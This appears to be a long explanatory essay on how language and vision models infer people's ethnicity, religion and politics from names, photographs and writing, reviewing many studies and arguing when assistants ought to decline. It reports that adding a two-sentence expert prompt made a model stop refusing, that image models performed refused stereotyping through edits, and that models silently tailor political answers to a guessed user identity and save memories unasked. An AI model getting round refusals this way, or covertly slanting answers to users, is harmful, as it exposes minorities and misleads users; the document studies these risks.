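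Dasanaike used North Carolina records, which show women's previous surnames, to study Hispanic women who had changed their surname and now shared a surname and address with a man of another race. The method correctly classified 10.9% of them from the new surname and 50.6% from the old one. Marriages like these explain roughly half of the accuracy gap between Asian men and women. A language model given the same married names would presumably make some of the same mistakes.

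Turning probabilities into labels adds error. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of being White and a 40% chance of being Black, giving each person the likelier label produces a list of 100 White people and no Black people. Adding up the probabilities gives the right totals of 60 and 40. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter their likeliest race under BISG, they overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities instead understated it by 1.4 points.

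Labels also make groups look more alike than they are, because each labelled group includes people who belong in another. Pipal and colleagues measured the gap between White and Black voters' registration as Democrats in North Carolina, and the labels from every tool they tried understated it by 36% to 65%. Percentages for each race are therefore more useful than labels to someone studying a group, as long as that person doesn't convert the percentages into labels.

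Leaving the hard cases blank does not avoid the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters in that study and was right about 89.3% of those. Pyethnicity, a free tool trained on voter files, was right about 90.0% of the same people, because Haiku had mostly labelled the easy cases. Haiku disproportionately answered "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it labelled were younger on average than those in the full sample. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, and Haiku's labels overstated that difference by 6 years.

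A researcher can plan around an outright refusal, but a half-filled column looks like usable data. If an assistant agrees to estimate ethnicity or religion from names, it should give probabilities for every row, or at least warn the user that the blanks are not random.

### "It cannot be known"

An assistant that declines to add the ethnicity column might explain that nobody can know a person's ethnicity from their name. That is strictly true but misleading, because the user asked for each person's *likely* ethnicity, which a model can often estimate quite well. The user may also discover this by asking another model.

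Names are sometimes unreliable evidence of ethnicity or religion. Gemini could not reliably identify Melkites in Lebanon or Dalits in Rajasthan by name. Common names can also mislead people in the United States. Lee appears on a list of Asian surnames that Chasalow and colleagues had a language model write, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

Some critics would say that even the good results don't carry over to new cases. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of name-based inference in language research, cites a study in which tools for inferring race and gender had error rates from 4.6% to 86%, and as high as 100% for some subgroups. It argues that nobody can put reasonable limits on the error in a new setting without self-reported data. This is a serious objection to assuming that the 83.8% figure from Florida would hold in, say, Nigeria.

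Dasanaike had three models label the same people in eight settings and found that the models agreed most where they were most accurate. They chose the same label for North Carolina voters 87.2% of the time and were right 78.4% of the time. For caste in Rajasthan, those figures fell to 30.7% and 35.0%. Disagreement is therefore an easily checked sign that the names carry little information. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right, since models trained on similar text can share a stereotype.

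Like OpenAI's rule on ungrounded inference, a rule against unreliable guesses would not protect the people who are easiest to identify. In Lebanon, it would protect Greek Catholics, who are already fairly well hidden by the names they share with other groups, but not the Armenian Orthodox. In India, it would protect a Dalit village head in Rajasthan better than a Dalit landowner in Bihar called Paswan, although the landowner is easier to identify and discriminate against. Where names clearly identify a minority, the reason for refusing has to be what someone might do with the list.

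An assistant can decline candidly by saying, for instance, "I could make a fair guess for many of these names, but I don't label people by religion without knowing what the list is for." This is less tidy than "I can't tell", but it is true and gives a user with a good purpose a chance to explain it.

### How much one refusal prevents

A user whose assistant refuses can often use another tool. Software for BISG is free, and so is pyethnicity, which labelled every North Carolina voter in Pipal and colleagues' sample and got 78.5% right. Large models with published weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, perform nearly as well as the best commercial ones. In Dasanaike's October tests, two such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came within a point of full-name BISG in every state when they reasoned before answering.

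A determined user can also build a small model. For the January paper, Dasanaike fine-tuned (further trained) three small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on names that Gemini had labelled, about 1,200 for each American state and 800 for Lebanon. The resulting models can run on an ordinary consumer computer.

| Accuracy after fine-tuning | Florida | North Carolina | Lebanon |
|---|---|---|---|
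| Gemini 3.0 Flash, for comparison | 83.3% | 71.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.7% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.7% | 67.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.7% | 68.0% | 52.0% |

These tests used only 200 or 300 names each, so Gemini's scores differ from those on the larger samples. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model was almost useless in Florida, scoring 7.3%. According to the October paper, Gemini's labels cost a few cents, and fine-tuning on people's true labels worked about as well. A government that already knows the ethnicity of 1,200 citizens could therefore fine-tune a small model without using the large one.

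A seemingly innocent request can also help someone infer ethnicity or religion on a large scale. The method of Chasalow and colleagues, ℓBISG, replaces the census surname table with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. It then estimates how names relate to groups by comparing where each is concentrated. An assistant that lists common Druze surnames hasn't labelled anybody, and forbidding the question would be unreasonable, since any student of Lebanon might ask it. But combined with a map of where the Druze live, such a list can help to estimate the probability that each voter in the country is Druze.

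Assistants also don't refuse very consistently. The prompt in Dasanaike's October paper told the model that it was an expert in American onomastics, the study of names, and listed the allowed categories. All 35 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Luna, gave a valid label for at least 1,973 of the 2,000 voters in every state. With a bare prompt containing little beyond the name and place, GPT-4o gave no valid label for 1,842 of 2,000 Florida voters, either because it declined or because it used a category of its own. With the expert prompt, it labelled them all. A user can therefore remove this safeguard by adding two sentences of context, so it mostly stops people who make little effort to get around it.

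A refusal can still stop people who won't go to much trouble, even if it does little to stop others. A landlord with 40 applications is unlikely to install a statistics package and match addresses to census areas to find out which applicants are probably Muslim. (BISG wouldn't work for this anyway, since the US surname tables cover race and not religion.) But he might well paste the names into a chat window. If the assistant refuses, he loses the only convenient method, and he may not want the information enough to look for another.

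Labelling names in bulk costs little. Pipal and colleagues paid about $28 per commercial model to label roughly 40,000 names. At that rate, ten million names would cost about $7,000, which a police force could easily afford. A person spending ten seconds on each name would need around 14 years of full-time work. Automation makes a list of that size practical, but a large organisation can get it from many suppliers or do the job itself with a small model. Limiting the number of names per request wouldn't help much, because 1,200 labels are enough to train such a model.

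Refusing makes the most difference where other tools work poorly. In Lebanon, the best of the small models scored about 10 points below Gemini, and the smallest scored more than 23 points below. Many countries have no public table linking surnames to sect or caste, so a large model may be the first practical tool for inferring either from a name. Dasanaike sees this as an advantage for research, noting that France bars the collection of racial and ethnic data and Turkey avoids it because the subject is politically sensitive. But if a country has kept such data out of its records to protect minorities, a model that can reconstruct the data from the electoral roll weakens that protection.

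The harm from refusals also depends on what alternatives users have. An American researcher whom an assistant refuses can use BISG and lose a few points of accuracy, but a researcher studying discrimination against Dalits may have no good substitute. Refusing to label names by race in the United States therefore changes little for honest or dishonest users. It changes more for both when the labels are sect in Lebanon or caste in India, so the assistant has better reason there to ask who wants the list and what will happen to it.

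## Reading politics from faces

Names are evidence of ethnicity and religion because communities hand them down. Michal Kosinski, who teaches organisational behaviour at Stanford University, argues that faces are also evidence of how people vote, though it is less obvious why they should be. His experiments show a small effect, but researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from the face itself.

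### A million profile photographs

In a 2021 study in *Scientific Reports*, Kosinski used one profile picture from each of 1,085,795 people on Facebook or a dating website. They lived in the United States, Canada and Britain, and all had described themselves as liberal or conservative. He cropped each picture tightly around the face and ran it through VGGFace2, a free face-recognition program that turns a face into a list of 2,048 numbers. Two pictures of the same person produce similar numbers. Kosinski then trained a simple statistical model to predict people's politics from these numbers, and tested it on faces that were not used in the training.

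The well-known 72% is the share of liberal–conservative pairs that the model classified correctly in the largest sample, American dating-site users. Its accuracy was 73% on the Facebook pictures, compared with 66% for predictions based on a 100-question personality test that the same people had taken. After training on American dating profiles, the model correctly classified 68% of Canadian pairs and 67% of British pairs.

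Kosinski puts human accuracy at 55%, only slightly better than chance. He took that figure from a review of earlier research, so people were not tested on the same photographs as the software.

### What the software may be using

Some of the accuracy comes from demographics. In the United States, men, older people and white people are more likely to be conservative, and a photograph usually shows gender, age and ethnicity. When Kosinski compared only pairs of the same age, gender and ethnicity, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, to between 65% and 71% depending on the sample. The matching was rough, because another program had estimated everyone's age and sorted them into four ethnic groups, none of them Latino. But he got 71% on a smaller set of Facebook pictures for which people had reported their own age and gender and a research assistant had labeled ethnicity, so bad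 labels probably don't explain much of the result.

People also choose how to pose. The liberals tended to face the camera more directly, and they looked surprised more often and disgusted less often. Head angle alone gave 58% accuracy and expression alone gave 57%, while glasses and facial hair were almost useless. Combining all of these gave 59%, far below the full model's 73% on the same pictures. Kosinski conceded that better measurements of these features might account for the whole effect.

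A Danish study shows how easily a model's predictions can depend on clues that nobody intended it to use. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, trained a model on about 3,300 portraits of candidates in local elections. They cropped the pictures around the face and removed the colour, since Danish parties of the left and right use red and blue. Then they mapped which parts of each picture affected the model's answer. For the men, these included shirt collars. After they cropped out the collars, the model was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

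### Faces without make-up, beards or smiles

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, tested whether the face itself indicates a person's politics, using laboratory portraits of 591 people. The participants wore identical black T-shirts, removed their jewellery and make-up, and shaved if necessary. They pulled back their hair and looked straight at the camera with relaxed faces. Each had also answered five questions about their politics, which gave a score from conservative to liberal.

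The researchers removed the part of the score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict, then tried to predict the rest from the face. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Age, gender and ethnicity alone gave 0.23, and adding the face raised this to 0.31. When the model was applied to the official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians, the correlation was 0.13 overall and 0.08 for the British.

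Kosinski and colleagues convert the earlier 72% into a correlation of 0.38. The same conversion, run backwards, gives a rough idea of what the newer figures mean:

| | Correlation | Correct on pairs | Correct on single faces, if half are conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile photographs (2021) | 0.38 | 72% | 66% |
| Laboratory portraits, demographics removed | 0.22 | 63% | 59% |
| Politicians' portraits | 0.13 | 57% | 55% |

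The drop from the first row to the second suggests that much of the signal in ordinary photographs comes from demographics and presentation, though it may also reflect the much smaller number of training faces. Predictions from the laboratory portraits had a typical error only about 2% smaller than predicting the average score for everyone.

Kosinski and colleagues point out that job interviews predict job performance about as well as the software predicts politics. They also report that human raters matched the software, with a correlation of 0.21, but the correlation for a single rater's guess was only 0.02. The 0.21 came from averaging 11 raters' guesses on the 145 faces that had enough ratings, and it was the highest correlation from 15 such averages. With 13 raters per face, which left only 59 faces, the correlation was again 0.02.

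The sample was also young, with an average age of 22, and included 341 Democrats but only 49 Republicans. The control for ethnicity had just two categories, "Caucasian" and everyone else. Repeating the test on the 436 "Caucasian" participants gave the same result, 0.22, but that label covers people of many ancestries, and ancestry may be correlated with both appearance and political views.

Of the facial measurements the researchers tried, only the size of the lower face was clearly related to politics. Liberals tended to have slightly smaller lower faces. One possible reason the researchers list is that people treat someone with a large jaw as dominant, and that person becomes more dominant as a result. If so, a person's face would be evidence of their politics partly because other people had judged them by it.

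### Physiognomy, or a warning?

The argument about Kosinski's work began with an earlier study, in which he and Yilun Wang used similar software to guess whether people were gay. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell recount in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that two large American LGBTQ organisations called the study "junk science". The three researchers themselves objected that the answers to a handful of yes/no questions about how people presented themselves predicted sexual orientation almost as well as the software did, according to the summary in Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*.

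That is a strong objection to the claim that software had detected sexual orientation from the shape of the face. It is weaker against the politics studies, because Kosinski's measures of presentation predicted politics much less accurately than the full model did, and a weak signal remained under laboratory conditions.

The same three critics make a broader case in *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, which discusses two papers that claimed to predict criminality from faces. Physiognomy is the old belief that a person's features reveal their character. Its history includes Nazi officials measuring skulls and noses to sort people into races. Kosinski replied that the lack of support for physiognomy's claims "does not automatically mean that they are all wrong" (quoted in The Debrief's *Disturbing Study Says Facial Recognition Can Determine Political Affiliation*).

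He is right about the logic, but the history also includes what people do once they believe faces can be read, and that belief does damage whether or not it is true. In Chicago Booth's *Why reading faces is a dangerous game*, Todorov, a psychologist who studies first impressions, notes that borrowers who look trustworthy are more likely to get loans, and at lower interest rates.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), Kosinski considers his politics result a warning, not a breakthrough. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, rejects this defence for software that guesses sexual orientation. In the institute's *Some AI just shouldn't exist*, she argues that researchers say they only want to show how scary such systems are, but then "explain in explicit detail how you would create such a system".

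Kosinski predicted people's politics from their faces using a free face-recognition program and textbook statistics, so publishing the method probably taught would-be abusers very little. It also showed the public roughly how large the risk was. These points don't justify an assistant guessing a stranger's politics for a user, because the stranger never sees the answer and so gets no warning.

### What general models do with a photograph

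An assistant would examine a photograph using a vision-language model, a general model that accepts pictures as well as text, rather than Kosinski's classifier. Recent tests of these models have mostly covered ethnicity, sexual orientation and character, with little on religion or politics. Their accuracy on politics is therefore uncertain, and the classifier's 72% would be a poor estimate of it.

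AI models can infer people's ethnicity from pictures. In *MMDT* (2025), a large set of safety tests, models predicted ethnicity more accurately than age. GPT-4V did best, although OpenAI had said the model refused most such requests. Claude and Gemini refused every time.

Models can also find clues that people miss. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and asked models and human volunteers to infer personal details about them. The models were more accurate than the volunteers on every attribute tested, but their explanations were much less reliable. The models often cited common objects such as mobile phones as important evidence when those objects had made their guesses worse. Users therefore can't judge such a guess by how sensible the stated reasons sound.

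Refusal rates vary widely between models. *VISTA* (2026) reports that four of six models almost never refused to answer questions about pictured people, while two smaller open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, refused between a third and two-thirds of the time. Both refused most often when the person was Asian. Qwen2-VL refused for 51% of Asian faces and 35% of Black faces. If the pictures were otherwise comparable, Qwen2-VL's refusals to judge people by their appearance depended partly on their ethnicity.

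Models that refuse to label a face may still carry out closely related tasks. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, showed image models from Google and OpenAI a computer-generated face and asked whether the person was gay or straight. Both consistently refused, and they refused more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay. But when asked to make the person in the photo look, for example, "Hispanic and gay", Google's model almost always complied, and OpenAI's complied with at least 70% of requests within five tries. Separate software could then tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time.

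Editing a picture like this makes no claim about the original person, so it isn't attribute inference. But it shows that the models have a fairly consistent stereotype of what a gay person looks like, which they would presumably use if they did answer the question.

Models judge character from faces much more readily. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) used computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had altered to look more or less competent to people. The faces don't belong to real people, so there is no right answer. Even so, when asked which of two people was more competent, GPT-4o chose the more competent-looking face in 88% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 89%, GPT-5 in 94% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 96%. GPT-5 also chose that face 97% of the time when asked whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up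 to fund or who should manage a pension.

The models had to pick one of the two faces. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o which person was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster, using only crimes for which it had given answers in a pilot. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time. Because the set-up encouraged an answer, the results can't show how often an assistant would make such judgments unprompted, but they show that a model can judge faces very consistently even when there is no right answer. *FairLens* (2026), which tests models on face-based judgments in hiring, law and health care, treats abstaining as the right response when the evidence is this thin.

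Clothes seem to matter more to these judgments than most other details of appearance. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces, changed one detail at a time and asked six open models to choose between descriptions such as "wealthy" and "poor". About 15 details accounted for nearly 80% of the changes in the models' answers, and style of dress had the largest effect. The clothing pictures showed the whole body and the others only the head and shoulders, which may have exaggerated the difference. If models judge politics in the same way, an assistant that seems to infer someone's politics from their face may be reacting to their clothes.

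### Badges, turbans and crosses

Before the main experiment, Datta and colleagues found that the image models sometimes added a rainbow pin or a flag to make someone look gay, so the researchers had to forbid symbols to get changes to the face itself. The models' shortcut makes sense because symbols, unlike jawlines, have a shared meaning.

People usually wear campaign badges to tell others something. An assistant can identify the party and explain what the slogan refers to. It can add that people who wear the badge generally support the party, though this person might be an actor in costume or have borrowed the coat. The user can check all of this against the picture, unlike a guess based on something about the person's eyes.

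Religious dress needs more care. In a photograph from Britain or Canada, a man in a turban is often a Sikh, but some Muslims and Hindus wear turbans too, and how he has tied it may be better evidence than the turban itself. A small cross on a necklace is weaker evidence still. The wearer may be a devout Catholic, or may have stopped going to church years ago and wear it because it was her grandmother's. As with the new neighbour's headscarf, the assistant can explain the object without inferring the wearer's religion.

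As with accents, good evidence of someone's politics doesn't make every use of it harmless. Suppose a user uploads 5,000 photographs from a demonstration and wants a list of everyone wearing a certain party's badge. The assistant could probably do this accurately, but the people in the photographs meant to show their politics to the crowd that afternoon, not to whoever is compiling the list. The assistant should refuse unless it has good evidence of a harmless purpose, and the clarity of the symbol strengthens the case for refusing.

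### What a weak signal is worth

If faces carry some information about politics, an assistant that replies "it's impossible to tell anything from a face" overstates its case. One could argue that it should give its best estimate with a suitable warning, as a weather forecaster would.

An estimate from a single photograph would be close to useless. Even a trained classifier that did as well as the one in the laboratory would raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to only about 59% on average, and no one has shown that a general assistant can match it. The assistant might do better by using age, gender and ethnicity, but then it would only be telling the user that older white men tend to be conservative, which it can say without a photograph. Saying so in response to a particular man's picture makes the general tendency sound like a finding about him.

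A weak signal is more useful to someone who has photos of many people. Suppose a campaign has photos of 10,000 people, half of them conservative, and a classifier as accurate as Kosinski's from 2021. If it contacts the 1,000 people with the most conservative scores, about 820 will be conservatives, compared with 500 if it picks at random. This again assumes that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and the true figure would be lower because real lists would include centrists. The roughly 180 errors matter little to the campaign because each one wastes only a leaflet.

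A government could use the same ranking to choose whom to question at a border, where mistakes would harm the people misclassified. If the government were looking for a small opposition group, most of the people it flagged would not even share the group's views. EU law bans some systems of this kind. Kosinski warns that even modestly accurate predictions can have large effects when applied to whole populations.

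Faces are only weakly linked to politics, which is another reason to refuse. An honest user with one photograph loses almost nothing if the assistant refuses, and the users who would gain most from an answer are those who can sort faces in bulk and ignore the mistakes. The assistant can still explain accurately why it declines: "Studies have found statistical links between faces and politics, but they're far too weak to tell you how this man votes."

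The assistant should respond differently when the picture is the user's own. Rasmussen and colleagues cite research in which people involved in hiring admitted that they would discriminate against applicants for their politics. A job-seeker might therefore ask whether her profile picture reveals her politics. The assistant can point out, for example, a union logo on her mug or a placard behind her, and suggest a tighter crop. It doesn't need to guess how she votes, and it has nothing useful to tell her about her facial features.

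## Inferring politics from what people write

A person's writing is usually a better guide to their politics than their face, even when the writing isn't about politics. Researchers began with simpler data than text. In 2013, Kosinski and two colleagues predicted private traits from the pages people had "liked" on Facebook. Methods like theirs needed data from many people whose traits the researchers already knew, so that a program could learn which likes went with which traits.

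Language models made that step unnecessary. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues had models guess Reddit users' traits. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) says this work showed that a model can often work out personal details from comments that never state them. Such tests mostly covered traits like age, income and location, but a March 2026 study did the same for party politics.

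### Republicans and Democrats on two websites

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model from Meta, could tell from pieces of writing on Debate.org and Reddit whether each writer was a Republican or a Democrat. Neither model had any special training for the task. Each also had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

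On Debate.org, pairs of users argued for and against a proposition. The researchers collected 22,265 arguments, on subjects from politics to music, by 3,511 debaters who had named their party on their profiles. The debaters were split almost evenly between the parties.

Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers assigned one. They took 1,000 people whose comments in r/Conservative averaged a score of zero or higher, and another 1,000 from r/democrats. They gathered up to 100 recent comments from each person, removed those posted in either of these two communities, and combined each person's remaining comments by community. When five people judged users' politics from a sample of comments, they agreed with the assigned labels 85% of the time on average.

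The scores below are macro F1, the average of a score for each party. A party's score falls when the model misses its members or wrongly labels other people as members. Random guessing gets 0.5. With two groups of equal size, macro F1 is usually close to ordinary accuracy.

| GPT-4o's score | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One person, from texts outside politics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
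| One person, from texts about politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

From a single text, GPT-4o did only moderately better than a coin toss, and Llama did barely better than one on Reddit, where it scored 0.534. Conventional classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled texts did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

The large improvement on Reddit came from combining a person's texts. The researchers tried a simple majority vote, an average that gave confident guesses more weight, and a vote among only the texts on which the model was most confident. The last method did best in 10 of 12 comparisons. It worked because GPT-4o's guesses were more accurate when its confidence was higher, ranging from about as good as chance at the lowest rating to scores above 0.8 at the highest. On Debate.org, the best result for topics outside politics used only 30% of each person's texts.

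"Outside politics" covered every category except the one called Politics. Religious debates (0.742) revealed people's politics almost as well as political ones, and science and health came next at about 0.69. Sport, music, fashion and films revealed much less. Some debates in these other categories could still be political, since one about abortion can be filed under Health and one about climate change under Science. The researchers therefore repeated the test after using other software to remove anything that might be openly political, and they report that accuracy stayed strong.

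The texts on which GPT-4o was confident often contained words such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift", while "car" and "space" appeared in texts where it was unsure. Some of these words come mainly from one party's supporters, but Democrats and Republicans on Debate.org mentioned the minimum wage about equally often, so the model must have used what they said about it.

Everyone in this study supported one of two parties, and most had done so publicly. The models also had to choose one of those parties, so, like Kosinski's face classifier, they could not correctly label anyone who supported neither. If 40% of the people on an ordinary list support neither party, and the method correctly labels 80% of the rest, it labels only 48% of the whole list correctly.

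### How weak clues add up

Suppose Democrats are 1.2 times as likely as Republicans to mention a certain band. If the two parties are the same size, someone who mentions it has about a 55% chance of being a Democrat, which is almost useless. But Bayes' rule lets an analyst multiply such ratios together:

odds after the clues = odds before × ratio of clue 1 × ratio of clue 2 × …

If ten clues of this strength all point to the Democrats, the odds that the writer is a Democrat are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, which is an 86% chance. Real people's clues are often mixed. If seven of the ten point to the Democrats and three to the Republicans, three on each side cancel out and the chance falls to 67%. Clues also overlap. Someone who writes about an electric car is more likely to write about solar panels too, so the second clue adds less than it would alone.

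A language model can infer someone's politics from the combined clues in their writing without explicitly adding them up. The writer may not have noticed any of these clues, and most would remain if the writer deleted their one post about an election.

In an April 2026 study, Agarwalla and Sayer turned Reddit comments into numbers for very simple classifiers and found such clues in unexpected places. Communities about feminism were not especially good for predicting gender, but r/BasicIncome, where people discuss money, was among the best communities for predicting traits overall. Its members often described their circumstances and sometimes stated a trait outright ("I'm a single male").

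The signal in their study was also fairly weak. The classifier did best on gender, where it beat always guessing the more common group by 0.25 in macro F1. If the groups are equal in size, always guessing one of them scores 0.33, so the classifier would have reached about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Agarwalla and Sayer had searched for promising pairs of trait and community before the final test, which makes the averages look better than they would for randomly chosen pairs. Their results support the idea that ordinary comments contain usable clues, but are little evidence of how well a simple classifier would do on politics, which they didn't test.

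### A commenter, a colleague and a list of accounts

In the March study, GPT-4o returned a party and a confidence rating in the required format for about 96% of the Debate.org texts and 97% of the Reddit ones, so it can't have refused many. Yet OpenAI's rules for the same model's voice feature required it to refuse to infer a speaker's politics from a recording. Yan and colleagues write that requests to infer traits from text look harmless and don't trigger refusals. They rely on research from 2024 and 2025, though, and newer assistants may behave differently.

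Suppose a user pastes in a stranger's comment about rent control and asks whether the writer is a Democrat. The assistant can explain what the comment argues and which party's politicians more often take that position. The user can check this explanation against the text. The assistant makes no claim about how the stranger votes, and one comment would be poor evidence for one anyway.

An assistant that can search the web could get much better evidence. Mireshghallah and Li treat inference and aggregation as separate threats. Aggregation means collecting scattered public facts. In their example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment inside a web page's code. An agent could combine the two by collecting everything posted under a username and inferring the writer's politics from it. The Reddit results suggest that collecting more posts would make the guess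 considerably more accurate. An assistant that would decline to label the stranger from 50 pasted comments should therefore also decline to find those comments itself.

The case of the colleague is easier. If a manager pastes in six months of a colleague's messages and asks how she votes, the assistant should decline, because the manager has plenty of text, knows who wrote it, and has some control over her career. The assistant can still help with whatever prompted the question. If the team chat keeps turning into an argument about the election, for example, the manager needs a rule for the chat, and can set one without knowing anyone's party.

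With a list of 5,000 accounts, the usual advice to state uncertainty can backfire. In a conversation, an honest confidence rating helps the user to discount a bad guess. Someone building a list can sort by the same rating, discard the accounts where the model is unsure, and keep those where it is usually right. Hedging on every row gives that person a better list. An assistant that has reason to refuse the labels should refuse the probabilities too. (Some uses of such a list would also break European law or the developers' own terms.)

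Some people with a list of accounts only want to study a group. The March study suggests using its method to trace how subjects such as pop music become partisan. This requires only totals by word and year, so an assistant could help write a program that saves those totals and deletes the guess about each account's politics, although it can't stop the user from changing the program later.

### Rewriting text to hide the writer

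People can also use a model to remove the clues from their own writing. Yan and colleagues propose a method in which one model guesses the writer's traits, as a snooper would, and explains step by step which details led to each guess. A second program picks out the words that seem to have influenced the guess most. Another model then rewrites those passages, and the process repeats.

The researchers tested the rewriting method on invented comments with known traits. GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring those traits fell from 71% to 27%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 68% to 24%. An older rewriting method lowered both models' accuracy by about as much. The effect of rewriting varied by trait. In a test on a small Llama model, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location but only from 51% to 41% for income.

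Rewriting the comments cut the accuracy of gender guesses from 79% to 53%. That is close to the best rewriting can do for a trait with two common values, because random guesses would be right about half the time. Party politics in the United States would have much the same limit, though Yan and colleagues didn't test it. Rewriting couldn't hide the politics of a post whose whole point is political, but it could help with posts about other things, with some loss of quality. A model that judged the rewritten comments on meaning, readability and invented details gave them about 87 out of 100.

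If someone asks an assistant, "What does this post give away about me?", the assistant has to make the same inference that it might refuse to make about a stranger. It should list the clues frankly, because a vague answer would leave the person exposed.

### When users ask about themselves

Someone who asks an assistant to infer how they probably vote has consented to the inference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can infer users' politics. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini for everyday questions. They sent an average of 90 queries each, on subjects such as coursework, cooking and travel. Two models then read each student's conversation and described the student's politics in a paragraph.

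The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. The models declined to guess politics far more often than personality, usually because the conversation contained nothing to base a guess on. The ratings may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, since many people would accept a description of themselves as pragmatic and concerned about fairness.

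When a user asks an assistant to guess his own politics, a refusal would protect nobody. A useful answer includes the reasons: "I'd guess you lean left, mainly because you've asked about joining a union and about rent control, but plenty of conservatives would ask about both." The user finds out what his chats reveal and can say if the guess is wrong.

The person typing might not own the account. A suspicious parent or a border guard with an unlocked phone could ask the same question, and the assistant would have no way of knowing. That risk is a good reason not to save the guess after the conversation ends, but it seems too remote to justify refusing every user who is curious about their own politics.

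### Adjusting answers without telling the user

A model can also act on clues about the user's politics without mentioning them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of ChatGPT, calls this implicit personalisation, in which a model deduces the user's background from details in the prompt and changes its answer to suit. The user hasn't agreed to this and can't correct a guess he never sees.

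An early test found that such clues could affect refusals. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) studied GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation opened with a short introduction from an invented user, followed by a request that the model sometimes refused. When asked for conservative arguments or policies, GPT-3.5 refused self-described conservatives 44% of the time and self-described liberals 76%. When asked for liberal ones, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%.

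Some of the invented users said only that they supported an American football team and didn't mention politics. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more closely GPT-3.5's refusals matched those it gave to declared conservatives, with a correlation of 0.42. It also treated Black, female and younger users more like liberals. However, ChatGPT had written the users' introductions, and Li and colleagues had to discard some sets as caricatures. The results are therefore better evidence of the model's own stereotypes than of how it treated real fans. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date.

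Two newer studies measured the political slant of models' answers rather than whether they refused. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models short invented news items with evidence for both left and right, and asked for an analysis. In some runs it also described the user to the model as one of nine American political types, such as "Progressive Left" or "Committed Conservatives". A panel of three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

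All 13 models moved towards the views they associated with the label. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 moved up to 9 points to the right for conservative users and 7 to the left for liberal ones, while Mistral Small 3.2 had a total range of 4 points. The label sometimes outweighed what the user said. When a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both answered almost 7 points further to the right than with no information about the user.

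A user would also find slant harder to notice when it came from a label than from a stated opinion, because the answers left out one side's facts less often. The judges found such omissions in 9% of answers when the model had no information about the user, 20% when it had only the label, and 28% when the user had stated an opinion.

However, Fu and colleagues' experiment encouraged this behaviour. They told the model that the analysis was for a user with the background described, and forbade it to mention the user's social category. Their results therefore show how easily a developer could use a few lines of instructions to make a model silently tailor its analysis, but not how much a model would tailor it if a label merely happened to be in its memory.

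Jain and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use by giving models only the students' real conversations. They asked the models to explain policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation. Overall, the conversation made no significant difference to how closely the explanations matched the student's views. But where a model had described a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved towards that student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The study had only 38 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with the worry that models guess users' politics without saying so and adjust their answers to match.

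It is sometimes fine for an assistant to take a user's politics into account. If a user says she is a Green Party volunteer and wants a leaflet, the assistant should write one for the Greens. But if another user asks a neutral question about a proposed tax cut, and the assistant leaves out the case for it because she seems left-wing, she gets a worse answer and would probably object if the assistant told her why. Unless she asks for one side, the arguments she gets shouldn't depend on a guess about how she votes.

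### What the assistant remembers

Memory features let an assistant carry such clues from one conversation to the next. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their chat histories. For 96% of the memories, they found no request to save anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

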